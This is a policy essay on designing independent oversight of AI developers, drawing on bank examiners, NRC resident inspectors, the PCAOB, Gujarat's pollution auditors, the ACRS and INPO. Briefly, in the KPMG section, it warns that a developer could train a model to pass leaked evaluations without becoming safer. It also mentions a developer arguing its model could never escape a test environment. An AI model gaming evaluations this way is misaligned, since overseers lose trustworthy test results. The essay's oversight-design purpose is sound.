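The study found that state supervisors were more lenient because they gave more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, because they had fewer resources. They may have cared about what would happen to their town if the bank stopped lending. The study found no sign that they were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. An evaluator who believes in an AI company's mission could be lenient for a reason similar to the supervisors' concern for their town, and neither a ban on owning shares nor a cooling-off period would help.

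Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) studied job moves directly in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, using the published CVs of a large sample of regulators. More regulators moved to banks when enforcement was intense, which is the opposite of what one would expect if examiners earned bank jobs by being lenient. The likelier explanation is that banks pay for people who understand complicated rules. Neither study measured how an examiner's judgement changes over years at the same bank, so there is little direct evidence for the OCC's five-year limit.

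### The NRC's ten-year limit

Until 1978, NRC inspectors worked from regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time at plants, much of it reading records. The NRC then stationed 20 of them full-time at 20 plants. It has since more than tripled its limit on how long they may stay.

The NRC limited resident inspectors to three years at a site until 1981, when it raised the limit to five. It had found no serious problem with inspectors' objectivity and was starting to place two or more at many sites. In 1983 GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors* argued against making every inspector move after a fixed time, but favored keeping managers' power to relocate individuals. The NRC hadn't yet enforced the limit, because moving would cost an inspector about $7,700 on average and the agency feared that many would resign.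 The yearly loss of reactor inspectors had already risen from 3.5% to 17% when the NRC reassigned regional inspectors to plants, and each replacement needed 18 to 24 months of training.

Most of the residents GAO interviewed said they needed one or two years to get to know a plant. Some said that after a couple of years they began to see patterns in faults that had first looked isolated, and the patterns led them to deeper problems. Learning the plant would therefore take 20% to 40% of a full tour under a five-year limit, and 10% to 20% under a ten-year limit.

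The NRC lengthened the limit from five years to seven in the late 1990s. By then, according to an NRC staff paper (1997), resident inspectors had less experience on average than in the past, and more of them had left in each of the previous four years. The NRC (1998) kept the seven-year limit because of its budget.

The latest change was also a response to a staffing problem. In September 2025 the commissioners approved a ten-year limit on postings because of "continued difficulty" in filling resident posts, according to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025). Inspectors live near their plants, so the old limit made them move house at least every seven years, as *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (Hanson, 2025) explains. The commissioners also opened the job to more kinds of scientist and told staff to let inspectors telework for up to three years after a tour, so that they needn't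 move immediately.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) had meanwhile found that one agency manual set a strict seven-year limit while another allowed exceptions, and warned that the inconsistency could create the appearance of a conflict of interest. The NRC kept the version with exceptions. When its staff recommended a ten-year limit, they concluded that other safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity.

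To support the change, the NRC's *Benchmarking* looked at five other federal agencies. At the Department of Energy, most site representatives stay at one facility for their whole career. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons sites, dropped its tour limits in 2022 because it cared more about keeping posts filled. The NRC concluded that none of the five was concerned about objectivity, but the comparison did not include a bank supervisor. The OCC had introduced rotation partly because critics thought its examiners had grown too close to the banks. The five agencies may also have been unconcerned about capture because they had not looked for it.

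### Safeguards during a tour, and the handover

The NRC now relies more on checks during an inspector's posting. Its *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* tells managers to talk to their resident inspectors several times a week, watch each one at work at least once a year if practicable, and record in the annual appraisal whether the inspector is still objective. The NRC counts hostility to the plant, as well as partiality towards it, as a loss of objectivity. Managers consider, among other things, whether the inspector verifies information from the plant. They also ask the plant's managers for feedback. A plant could use this to get a strict inspector into trouble, so senior NRC managers have to check whether complaints are justified.

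Each resident must also spend at least a week a year inspecting another site. This takes little time and is probably quite effective. One inspector told GAO in 1983 that seeing other plants helped him judge whether a plant was clean enough. Inspectors must disclose existing relationships with plant staff, and the NRC discourages them from going to social events that plant employees take part in, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* (2022).

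Most sites have two residents, each of whom can notice if the other is losing perspective, and regional specialists also visit. However, changes the NRC made in 2026 are making the regional visits smaller and less frequent, and NRC staff estimated that a proposed overhaul would cut direct inspection hours by 38%. Longer tours for residents would be easier to defend if outsiders visited more often.

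The handover rules are flexible. The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) allows a successor to start up to 12 months before the current inspector's tour ends, but doesn't require any overlap. For residents at certain nuclear fuel plants, the NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) suggests about three months of overlap and requires approval for more than six. It also says that a proper handover is often impossible when someone leaves suddenly. At reactors, a former resident can return to the same site after at least four years elsewhere, if regional managers record their reasons. This recovers some lost knowledge without much risk, especially if the plant's senior managers have changed since.

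### Six evaluators without an agency

METR has more people at Anthropic than the NRC usually has at a reactor site. But NRC residents follow procedures that specify which activities to sample, at a plant whose design changes slowly. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people can't audit a frontier AI lab, and that just reading what employees can read would take most of their time. He noted that large banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established process. He is probably right that six people can't cover the whole company, but they could do useful work on a few well-chosen risks.

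The biggest difference is that METR has no legal power. Anthropic lets METR in by agreement, so it can narrow the agreement or decline to renew it, and METR could do little except complain publicly. A bank that shut out its examiners would be breaking the law. Examiners don't always use their legal power, as Silicon Valley Bank showed, but an examiner who hesitates at first can still insist later.

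Examiners and inspectors get government salaries, but the companies they oversee help fund them. The OCC raises its money through compulsory fees on banks, and the NRC bills plants for inspection hours. Examiners are protected because the company can't choose them, negotiate their fee or stop paying. METR takes no fee from Anthropic, which arguably makes it more independent, but it depends on donors who can stop giving. If developers paid a compulsory fee to a common body that hired the evaluators, AI auditing would be closer to the bank model without using taxpayers' money.

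The permanent agency behind a resident inspector would be the hardest part to copy. The inspector has a manager who watches for lost objectivity, specialists to call, and colleagues elsewhere who can take over. METR can supply some of this, and an outside board with a secretariat could supply more. The board could start by copying the week that NRC inspectors spend at another site. For example, two evaluators from Anthropic could spend a week with Apollo's team at OpenAI, looking only at how the company records and follows up incidents. OpenAI might accept that, since the visitors would see nothing about how its models work.

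A sensible tour length for AI evaluators depends on what they need to remember. Knowledge of a particular model goes out of date within months, but knowing which records to ask for, and which managers give straight answers, could stay useful for years. Suppose each of the six evaluators served three years and two left every year, after a three-month handover. Four members of the team would always have at least a year's experience, as long as nobody left early. But over six years, 18 people would have learned Anthropic's secrets, compared with six under a ten-year limit with no early departures.

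## Company auditors and their regulator: rotation, appointment and leaks

Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors work for the government. Most people who audit company accounts work for private firms such as EY and KPMG, which the audited company hires and pays. The six signatories of the White House Accord are hiring their AI auditors in much the same way, so they could run into problems that financial auditing has had for decades.

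An audit firm examines a listed American company's accounts and publishes an opinion on them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) then inspects some of the firm's audits to see whether it did the work properly, but doesn't repeat the audits or rule on the companies' accounts.

### A board with exactly two accountants

Congress created the PCAOB in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. According to the U.S. Code's *Commission rules and enforcement*, the board has five members, whom the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints after consulting the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury. Exactly two members must be or have been certified public accountants. If one of them is the chair, he or she must not have practised in the five years before joining.

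The Act doesn't explain the limit, but it was probably meant to stop the profession from policing itself. Until 2002 it largely did, with audit firms reviewing each other's work, but the Enron scandal discredited that system. The three non-accountants can outvote the two guaranteed accountants, who can tell their colleagues how an audit works in practice. All five members must understand company disclosures and what auditors have to do.

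An AI board could copy this rule by giving exactly two of five seats to people who had worked for a developer or an AI audit firm. This would fix the number of outsiders, which Brundage and colleagues leave open. But the other three seats would be harder to fill than the PCAOB's. Many investors, lawyers and bank regulators can read a set of accounts, but few people can judge a test of a frontier model unless they have worked for a company that builds or tests such models. Such a board would probably need a stronger technical staff than the PCAOB's board does.

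PCAOB members work full-time and can't have another job. They can serve up to two five-year terms, and the first members' terms were staggered so that roughly one seat would open each year. They can't share in an audit firm's profits, though they may keep a fixed pension from one. Rosenbacke and colleagues would ask who can fire these supervisors and who pays their pensions. The SEC can fire them, and in some cases an audit firm that the PCAOB inspects pays their pensions. A fixed pension doesn't rise or fall with a member's decisions, but a retired partner might still worry about a penalty large enough to put the old firm out of business.

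Permanent staff, rather than the board's members, carry out the inspections. They choose which audits to examine, read the work papers (the auditor's record of what it tested and concluded) and question the people who did the audit. The Act requires annual inspections of firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and inspections at least every three years for smaller ones. The board may delegate its functions to staff if it can review their decisions, and may pay them at private-sector rates. Because they do this work, inspectors hold much of the board's institutional memory. They also know which audits the board will examine next, which is valuable information to the firms.

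The public sees only part of what inspectors find. The cover of the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) says that the public version omits parts of the full report to comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Under the Act, criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay confidential if the firm addresses them to the board's satisfaction within twelve months. This gives the firm a good reason to fix its faults quickly, but a company choosing an auditor may never learn that the faults existed. For this reason, Manheim and colleagues want AI auditors to report serious failures even after they have been fixed.

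### The PCAOB in 2026

The Act originally let the SEC remove a PCAOB member only for good cause. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down this protection in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*. It reasoned that the president couldn't freely dismiss the SEC's commissioners either, so board members had two layers of protection from him. Since then, the SEC has been able to dismiss members without cause.

In January 2026, the SEC named a new PCAOB chair and three other members in a single announcement (Newsfile, *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB*, 2026). Only George Botic, the acting chair, stayed on. The announcement gives end dates for three of the new terms, in 2027, 2029 and 2030, so the terms are still formally staggered. But a member whose term has ended stays until the SEC names a successor, and the SEC can dismiss members before their terms end. Staggered terms therefore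 preserve experience only if the appointing body fills each seat on time and does not dismiss members early.

The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, retired from EY in 2019 after forty years there. Another new member, Kyle Hauptman, was not sworn in until August (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB swears in new board member*). The board's chief auditor, Barbara Vanich, was due to leave in July after 17 years (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB chief auditor to depart*). The board also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*) and change how it inspects firms (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). New leaders may have good reasons for such changes, but with four new members, the board will depend heavily on its remaining staff to know why the old arrangements existed.

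The PCAOB gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on listed companies and broker-dealers, so an audit firm can't punish it by withholding payment. But the SEC approves its budget. For 2026 the SEC cut the total by 9.4% to $362.1 million, the chair's pay by 52% and other members' pay by 42%, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, called the fee effectively a tax and said the cuts didn't make the board's mission less important. The pay cuts are defensible because members had earned far more than most federal officials, but they go against the advice of Brundage and colleagues, who want an AI oversight body to pay more than government normally does.

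Congress could also abolish the board, and a compulsory fee does not protect a supervisor from politicians as it does from the firms it inspects. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have moved the board's work to the SEC, but the provision violated the Senate's rules.

### Replacing the partner or the whole firm

A lead partner takes responsibility for the firm's opinion in each audit. Partner rotation replaces the lead partner with a colleague, who inherits the files and usually much of the team. Firm rotation brings in a competitor, which starts almost from the beginning. The United States requires only partner rotation, while the European Union requires both for listed companies, banks and insurers.

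| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Lead partner | Five years, then five years away | Seven years, then three years away |
| Audit firm | No limit | Ten years, then four years away |

EU countries can extend the ten-year limit to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or to 24 if it appoints two firms to audit jointly. In the United States, Congress deliberately left compulsory firm rotation out of the 2002 Act, although three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour of it (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). The PCAOB asked for comments on the idea in 2011 and later dropped it after strong opposition.

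Italy has required firm rotation since the 1970s, so researchers can study it over a long period. For much of that time, a listed company appointed an audit firm for three years and could renew the appointment twice, for a maximum of nine years.

Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, compared fees, working hours and the quality of reported earnings before and after compulsory changes of auditor in Italy. A new firm worked about a sixth more hours than normal in its first year for a fee about a sixth lower, then raised its fees in later years. The quality of clients' reported earnings was worse in the first three years after a change than later. Firms showed no sign of slacking before they left.

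*Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (2016), by Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, also studied listed Italian companies and found more cautious accounting in an audit firm's last three years than in the first six. This fits the first study, but the explanation is different. The firm has a reason to please the client during the first six years, when it hopes to be reappointed, but not in the last three, when it will lose the client regardless.

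How long auditors should serve depends on why new ones do worse. If they are still learning, they should stay longer. If they want to be reappointed, a single non-renewable term would be better, even a fairly short one. Both explanations are probably partly true. A new firm doesn't know which subsidiary keeps poor records or which manager gives optimistic estimates, and it often has to ask the client's own staff to explain unusual items. Resident nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty at a new plant.

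Partner rotation seems to lose less knowledge, because the new partner can still read the firm's files and ask people who worked on earlier audits. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), Lennox, Wu and Zhang compared Chinese companies' accounts before and after audit. They found that auditors made corrections more often in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The new partner presumably noticed things that the old one had stopped questioning, and the old one may have corrected more because a colleague would soon see the work.

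These studies conflict partly because they measure different changes and because nobody can observe the quality of an audit directly. The Italian studies infer it from patterns in clients' earnings, which also depend on the client's managers and the economy. Counts of corrections are also an imperfect measure, because a company with a careful finance department needs fewer of them. The PCAOB had not settled the matter more than twenty years after its creation. Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities* (2026) reports that Botic wanted views on whether the board should adopt a formal definition of audit quality.

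Studies of American companies have another problem, because changes of auditor there are usually voluntary. Companies in trouble may be more likely to replace their auditor or lose one, so a weak first year under a new auditor might reflect the client's condition more than the auditor's inexperience. Evidence from Italy, where rotation is compulsory, avoids much of this bias, but it covers only one country, whose companies may not be typical.

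For AI, this evidence favours changing the lead evaluator more often than the organisation. For example, METR could replace the head of its Anthropic team after three years but keep the other staff and the files. If critics are right that METR itself is too close to Anthropic, this would do little to fix the problem. Changing organisations would address it, but the new organisation would need time to learn how Anthropic works and access to METR's old evidence.

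### Gujarat's auditors for hire

The Indian state of Gujarat already limited how long an auditor could keep the same client, but its audits were still unreliable. Since 1996, many polluting factories there have had to hire a private firm to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state's pollution regulator. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Its teams had to be recertified every two years, and the regulator could disqualify a firm that lied.

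None of this stopped auditors from inventing results. An audit could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), but taking the measurements properly at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so a firm charging so little can't have taken all the samples. The three-year limit didn't help much because an auditor who left one plant could use a reputation for leniency to win work at the next.

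If one of the Accord's signatories hires an auditor for a small fraction of what Brundage and colleagues estimate even the lowest level of AI audit would cost, outsiders should ask which tests the auditor will leave out.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment to see whether a different market would produce more honest reports. The sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 plants under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

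1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a modest profit. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 on average.
3. Technical staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
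4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

The colleges were not allowed to audit these plants themselves, so they did not compete with the firms they checked. Late in the second year, they also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups, which is rarely possible in studies of financial audits.

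Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They also tended to choose numbers that wouldn't attract attention. For suspended particles in the air, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the repeated readings did. The auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit, compared with 59% in the repeated readings.

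The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some misreporting continued. Among plants under the new rules, 39% of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeated readings.

### Which part of the experiment worked?

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement came from each part of the new rules, because every plant under them got all the parts at once. There were too few plants to test the parts separately. They also argue that some parts would achieve little alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee without any checks can keep the extra money. Pooled payment doesn't help much if plants can still choose a lenient auditor. Repeated readings do little to deter auditors when leniency wins them more business. An assigned auditor still needs a fee that covers the tests.

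Some audit firms audited plants in both groups at the same time and reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so the result wasn't simply due to more honest firms joining the experiment or to firms having more money overall. There is also some evidence that paying for accuracy had its own effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling through the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonuses began in January, with no such jump in the other group. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers didn't assign the bonuses at random, and something else might have changed that month.

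The repeated readings also seem to have helped. Auditors working under the old rules were more accurate when the colleges had recently re-checked one of their plants, apparently because they realised it could happen again. Duflo and colleagues call this tentative. They do not estimate the separate effects of random assignment or pooled payment, the two parts that would be easiest to adopt in AI auditing.

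Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This makes sense because the regulator was far more likely to punish extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where the excess was less than half the limit. Honest reports reduced pollution where the plant expected a serious penalty. The Accord has no penalties, so even an honest AI audit might change little unless customers, insurers or a government act on it.

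The whole scheme cost around $1,300 per plant, and the researchers estimated the benefits at $7,300, though they consider both figures far from definitive. The scheme also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people repeating the readings might have started to collude with the auditors.

An AI version would have to work with far fewer auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while perhaps a handful of organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks. An outside board could pick an auditor at random from those with the right skills and no serious conflict of interest. With only three candidates, a company would still have a one-in-three chance of getting its favourite, but it couldn't reward a lenient auditor with another contract.

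Duflo and colleagues suggest that financial auditors might need assignments longer than a year because learning a client's books takes time. The same applies to auditors of AI developers. A single assignment of about four years, which the company could neither end nor renew, would fit both explanations of the Italian results, because it would give the auditor time to learn and remove the hope of reappointment.

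Repeating a fifth of the tests would also be feasible if the developer kept the tested version of the model available and gave a second team the same access. This works best for results that two teams can measure in the same way, such as how often a model completes a simulated cyberattack. It works less well for judging whether managers took a warning seriously, because the second team would hear rehearsed answers.

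### How KPMG learned which audits to fix

Auditors in Gujarat were not told which readings the colleges would repeat, but KPMG's American firm found out which of its audits the PCAOB would inspect. The firm had done badly in earlier inspections and had made improving its results a priority, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019).

The information reached KPMG through three current or former PCAOB employees, each of whom had joined KPMG or was seeking a job there. Brian Sweet left the regulator for KPMG in 2015 and soon afterwards asked a former colleague, Cynthia Holder, for confidential PCAOB documents. The SEC found that she sent them while looking for a job at KPMG, which then hired her. In 2016 and 2017 a third PCAOB employee, Jeffrey Wada, gave Holder plans for upcoming inspections, and in 2017 he too was seeking a job at KPMG. According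 to the SEC, the leaked information covered which audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, how it selected them and what it would focus on.

After KPMG had published its audit opinions, its staff used the 2016 list to review the selected audits and revise the work papers. The SEC found that this led to a "substantial improvement" in that year's inspection results. So for a while, KPMG's audits would have appeared to be improving in the PCAOB's own figures. The scheme ended in 2017, when others at KPMG discovered it and reported it to the firm's leaders, the SEC said. The regulator's own controls had not detected it in the previous two years.

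KPMG admitted the facts in the SEC's order and paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered widespread cheating on internal training exams. In a 2019 criminal trial, a jury acquitted Wada and David Middendorf, a KPMG executive, of conspiring to defraud the SEC but convicted them of wire fraud. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, and both remained free while they appealed.

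The wire fraud law covers schemes to obtain money or property. After later court decisions narrowed the meaning of "property", prosecutors conceded in a 2023 filing, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Motion Information Statement*, that the inspection lists didn't qualify, because their value lay only in regulating firms. The appeals court agreed that December to send the case back for dismissal, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*. The convictions of Holder, Sweet and two others who had pleaded guilty have also been thrown out. Holder had already served eight months by then, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024).

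The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's cooling-off rule would not have kept any of the three out of KPMG, because it limits what people can do in a new job without barring them from taking it. It bars former PCAOB members from practising before the PCAOB for a year and lets the PCAOB set a similar period, of up to a year, for former staff. A one-year ban on working for an inspected firm would have made Sweet's knowledge of current inspections much less useful by the time he arrived. It wouldn't have stopped Wada from passing on the lists, because he was still at the PCAOB when he did so.

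An AI board would face the same danger, perhaps to a greater degree. A developer that knew which tests were coming could train its model to pass them without making it safer, much as KPMG improved selected files without improving its audits in general. Few evaluators understand frontier models, and developers can offer them very attractive jobs.

The board could therefore require staff to report their first conversation with a developer about a job, and remove their access to that developer's file the same day. It could also choose some tests at random shortly before running them, so no list of those tests exists to leak months ahead. Few people need to know the full schedule, and the secretariat can log who opens it. The KPMG prosecutions are a good reason for the contracts, or preferably the law, to set specific penalties for leaking test plans, since general fraud law may not cover such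 leaks.

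## Nuclear safety: a part-time expert committee and an institute staffed partly by peers

An AI board will probably never employ all the experts it needs. Two long-standing nuclear safety bodies in the United States combine borrowed experts with permanent staff. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards uses part-time specialists to review licence applications for the NRC. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up and funds, sends engineers from one company's plants to help inspect another's.

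### Part-time members with a permanent office

Congress created the advisory committee by law, so the NRC can't abolish it. Under *42 USC 2039*, it has up to 15 members, whom the NRC's commissioners appoint to four-year terms. Members choose their own chair and are paid by the day. According to the NRC, they normally serve no more than three terms, or twelve years. Their fields range from metallurgy to digital control systems, and the committee can hire consultants for particular issues.

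The commissioners replace members a few at a time. In August 2024, they appointed two new members and reappointed two others, according to Nuclear News' *NRC appoints new members to ACRS* (2024). A committee of this size can take on two newcomers without much trouble.

The conflict rules are fairly demanding. PolicyRisk's *Join NRC's Unpaid Nuclear Safety Brain Trust*, a summary of a 2026 vacancy notice (members do receive daily pay, despite the title), reports that candidates must be US citizens and may have to sell securities, end contracts or grants, and disclose financial transactions. A professor whose laboratory depends on a reactor company's grant might therefore have to choose between the grant and the committee. Many AI researchers would face the same choice if a board applied these rules to funding from developers.

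Like Meta's Oversight Board, the committee has a permanent office, run by an executive director. The office's staff organise the committee's work, arrange appointments and pay, and give members technical support.

By law the committee meets in public unless a specific exception allows it to close a session. Its reports on licence applications must be public, except for classified information. Members can read confidential material, and NRC staff sometimes send them draft chapters that the public can't see. So outsiders can usually follow the committee's reasoning even when they can't read all the evidence.

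### One reactor, from application to letter

In March 2024 TerraPower applied to build a reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, that is cooled by liquid sodium instead of water. A subcommittee under Thomas Roberts handled most of the advisory committee's review. Roberts notes in his slides, *ACRS Subcommittee Review of Kemmerer Construction Permit Application*, that most American experience with such reactors is more than 30 years old.

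The subcommittee limited its review to four subjects: how the reactor controls the heat it produces, how it removes that heat, how it keeps radioactive material in, and whether the safety case was good enough as a whole. Members then questioned TerraPower and the NRC's staff over five days in October 2025. Roberts took a draft letter to the full committee, which completed its review on 5 and 6 November and sent the final letter ten days later.

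In its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application* (2025), the committee supported the permit. It also listed matters that need special attention before TerraPower gets a separate licence to operate the plant, including sodium fires, earthquakes and proof that the passive cooling works.

One of these matters was whether TerraPower had to design its plant for an accident in which nuclear fuel shifts into a more reactive arrangement and releases a burst of energy. Designers of earlier sodium-cooled reactors had considered such an accident. TerraPower told the committee that it would show the accident to be too unlikely to be credible, and so would not design the plant specifically for its consequences. The committee accepted this for the construction permit, but said it would examine the justification when TerraPower applied to operate the reactor. An AI developer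 might similarly argue that its model could never escape a test environment, so nobody needs to plan for an escape. A board could let the developer continue training but refuse to accept that argument for release until it had examined the evidence.

The letter is also an easy way to preserve institutional memory. Several members may have left by the time the operating application arrives, but their successors will have a public list of what the committee wanted to see and why.

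The committee took less than six weeks from its first subcommittee meeting to its letter, which would fit between two major AI model releases. But the NRC's staff had already had the application for more than 18 months, and the committee worked partly from their draft evaluation. When the staff sent some of the chapters, they warned that the draft could still change. An AI board that copied the committee without anything like the NRC's staff behind it would have to rely on the developer's own account or wait much longer.

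The committee's advice isn't binding. After the letter, the NRC's staff finished their own evaluation and the commissioners still had to vote on the permit. But a public letter makes an objection awkward to ignore, because the commissioners would have to explain themselves if the objection later proved right.

### The 2025 order to do less

By the time of the Kemmerer review, President Trump had already narrowed the committee's role. In an executive order of 23 May 2025, he told the NRC to cut the committee's personnel and functions to the legal minimum (White House, 2025). The committee's reviews of permits and licences are to focus on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues. It takes on other work only when the commissioners direct it to, according to PolicyRisk (2025). The commissioners also had to approve its search for a new member in 2026, which they did in April in a memo from Safford.

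The case for a narrower role is reasonable. Fifteen part-time members have limited hours, and reviewing a familiar design yet again takes time they could spend on a new one. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2023), which had earlier argued for quicker licensing of advanced reactors, wanted the committee's work to fit better with the efficiency Congress expects of the NRC, but without diminishing the committee's role in resolving key technical issues. The order contains no commitment to preserve that role.

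A commentary published on Energy Central objected that the order repeats old industry complaints about the NRC and contains historical and technical misinformation. A more practical problem is that someone has to decide what counts as novel, often before anyone has examined the application closely. If the commissioners control the committee's other work, they can also keep it from examining questions they would rather not answer.

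Kemmerer is a poor test of these worries because almost everything about the reactor was new, so the committee had plenty to review even under the order. The order should have a larger effect on reviews of familiar designs. If only novel models went to an audit board, AI developers would have an incentive to describe each new model as a minor update. The nuclear committee has some protection because the law requires it to review every application for a construction permit or operating licence for the main types of reactor. An AI board's founding document could likewise list reviews that nobody may cancel, such as one before the release of any model above an agreed level of capability.

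### Engineers on loan from other companies

US utilities founded INPO in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania damaged a reactor's fuel. INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. Its 22 members are all the organisations licensed to build or run commercial nuclear plants in the US. They pay most of its annual budget of about $110 million, and its board is made up of members' chief executives and INPO's own chief executive. An advisory council of 10 to 15 people from outside the industry can comment but has no vote on the board.

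INPO has about 305 permanent employees. Members also lend it staff for 18 to 24 months at a time, and people on loan or in similar liaison posts make up about a third of its technical staff. For 2025 INPO expected to borrow about 650 more people for short assignments, such as a single plant visit. Some permanent employees also go on loan to utilities. Jeff Place, an executive who had spent 26 years at INPO, told Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, that he had done so.

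The borrowed engineers know how plants work now, whereas a permanent inspector can easily lose touch after a decade in an Atlanta office. They also bring home what they learn. An engineer who sees a better way of maintaining pumps at another company's plant is supposed to copy it, so the lending company gets something in return for months of a good employee's time.

An INPO team visits each plant about every two years, alternating between a full peer review with roughly 18 to 25 experts and a smaller check. INPO follows the rules of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which the industry founded after Chernobyl, in the full reviews. The smaller check starts with a core team of four, only one of them an industry peer, and INPO adds people if the plant has been performing poorly. On both kinds of visit, the team watches operators handle simulated emergencies and compares the plant with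 standards that often go beyond the NRC's rules.

The teams arrive with some knowledge of the plant. An INPO monitoring leader follows about six plants continuously, using their operating data and talking to their managers, and sends each American plant's leaders a summary twice a quarter. Resident nuclear inspectors said they needed a year or two to get to know a plant. The monitoring leader, a permanent employee, solves much of this problem by retaining that knowledge between visits, so the visiting peer only needs expertise in a particular area, such as maintenance.

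### Who gets the results

INPO gives the plant a score from 1 to 5 and tells the utility's chief executive the result at an exit meeting. Team members can also pass on impressions they can't fully document, so the company can investigate possible problems before they affect the plant. Evaluators would be much less likely to share these impressions if they might appear in a newspaper.

The report also goes to the industry's collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and the results affect what members pay for insurance. If a company doesn't fix serious problems, INPO's chief executive can raise them with the company's chief executive, then with its board of directors. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership.

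Members may not pass INPO's reports to outsiders or use its information to gain a competitive advantage. INPO argues that plant employees speak frankly only because they trust that nobody will misuse what they say. It still shares lessons widely inside the industry, though not the details of a particular plant's evaluation. Companies must report important events to INPO, and reports in the most urgent category must arrive within six business days. INPO then sends warnings to all its members, who must act on the recommendations in the most serious ones.

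There is also an exception for breaches of the law. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules, it tells the company first, but makes sure the NRC hears of it if the company doesn't report it. An AI review body could adopt the same exception, which would let employees discuss ordinary mistakes privately without letting the company hide illegal ones.

INPO accredits training programmes differently. Its staff examine each programme, but an independent board decides whether to accredit it and can later put it on probation or withdraw its accreditation. The board has a pool of 16 to 24 people, some of them nominated by the NRC. Each decision goes to a panel of five, three of whom must come from outside the nuclear utilities, so outsiders have a majority, as they do on the PCAOB. This arrangement seems safer than INPO's main board, on which companies oversee their own reviewer.

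### Record lows and a corroded reactor

American plants have improved a great deal since 1979. INPO reports that the typical plant now achieves more than 93% of its possible output, and that workers' radiation doses and accident rates are near their lowest ever, though plants had more emergency shutdowns in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's lobby group, NEI, attributes twenty years of better performance to the utilities, INPO, a strong NRC and a change in how the NRC regulates. These causes are hard to separate because every American plant has been under both INPO and the NRC.

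Outsiders also have trouble checking INPO's progress. INPO wants to cut the number of events that could lead to something worse to half the 2021 level. In January 2025 it wrote that this was "proving to be challenging". A year later Place said the industry had beaten its annual targets every year. Both could be true if the early targets were easy, but the public can't see the plant-by-plant data needed to check.

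The best-known study of INPO is Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, which Scholz (1995) reviewed. The title refers to the utilities, any of which could suffer from an accident at another's plant. Rees argued that INPO succeeded largely because executives put pressure on each other, and that this pressure worked partly because the NRC backed it. His argument is persuasive, but he studied a single industry that was changing in many ways at once after Three Mile Island.

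The corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio is the best-known failure of this system. Cooling water had seeped through cracks in the lid of the reactor vessel and evaporated, leaving boric acid that ate a cavity in the steel. In April 2002 the NRC reported that the damage had reduced safety margins more than any event since Three Mile Island. On the same day, according to *Rapid Regulator Response* (Lochbaum, 2016), it announced that it rated Davis-Besse among the country's best-performing plants.

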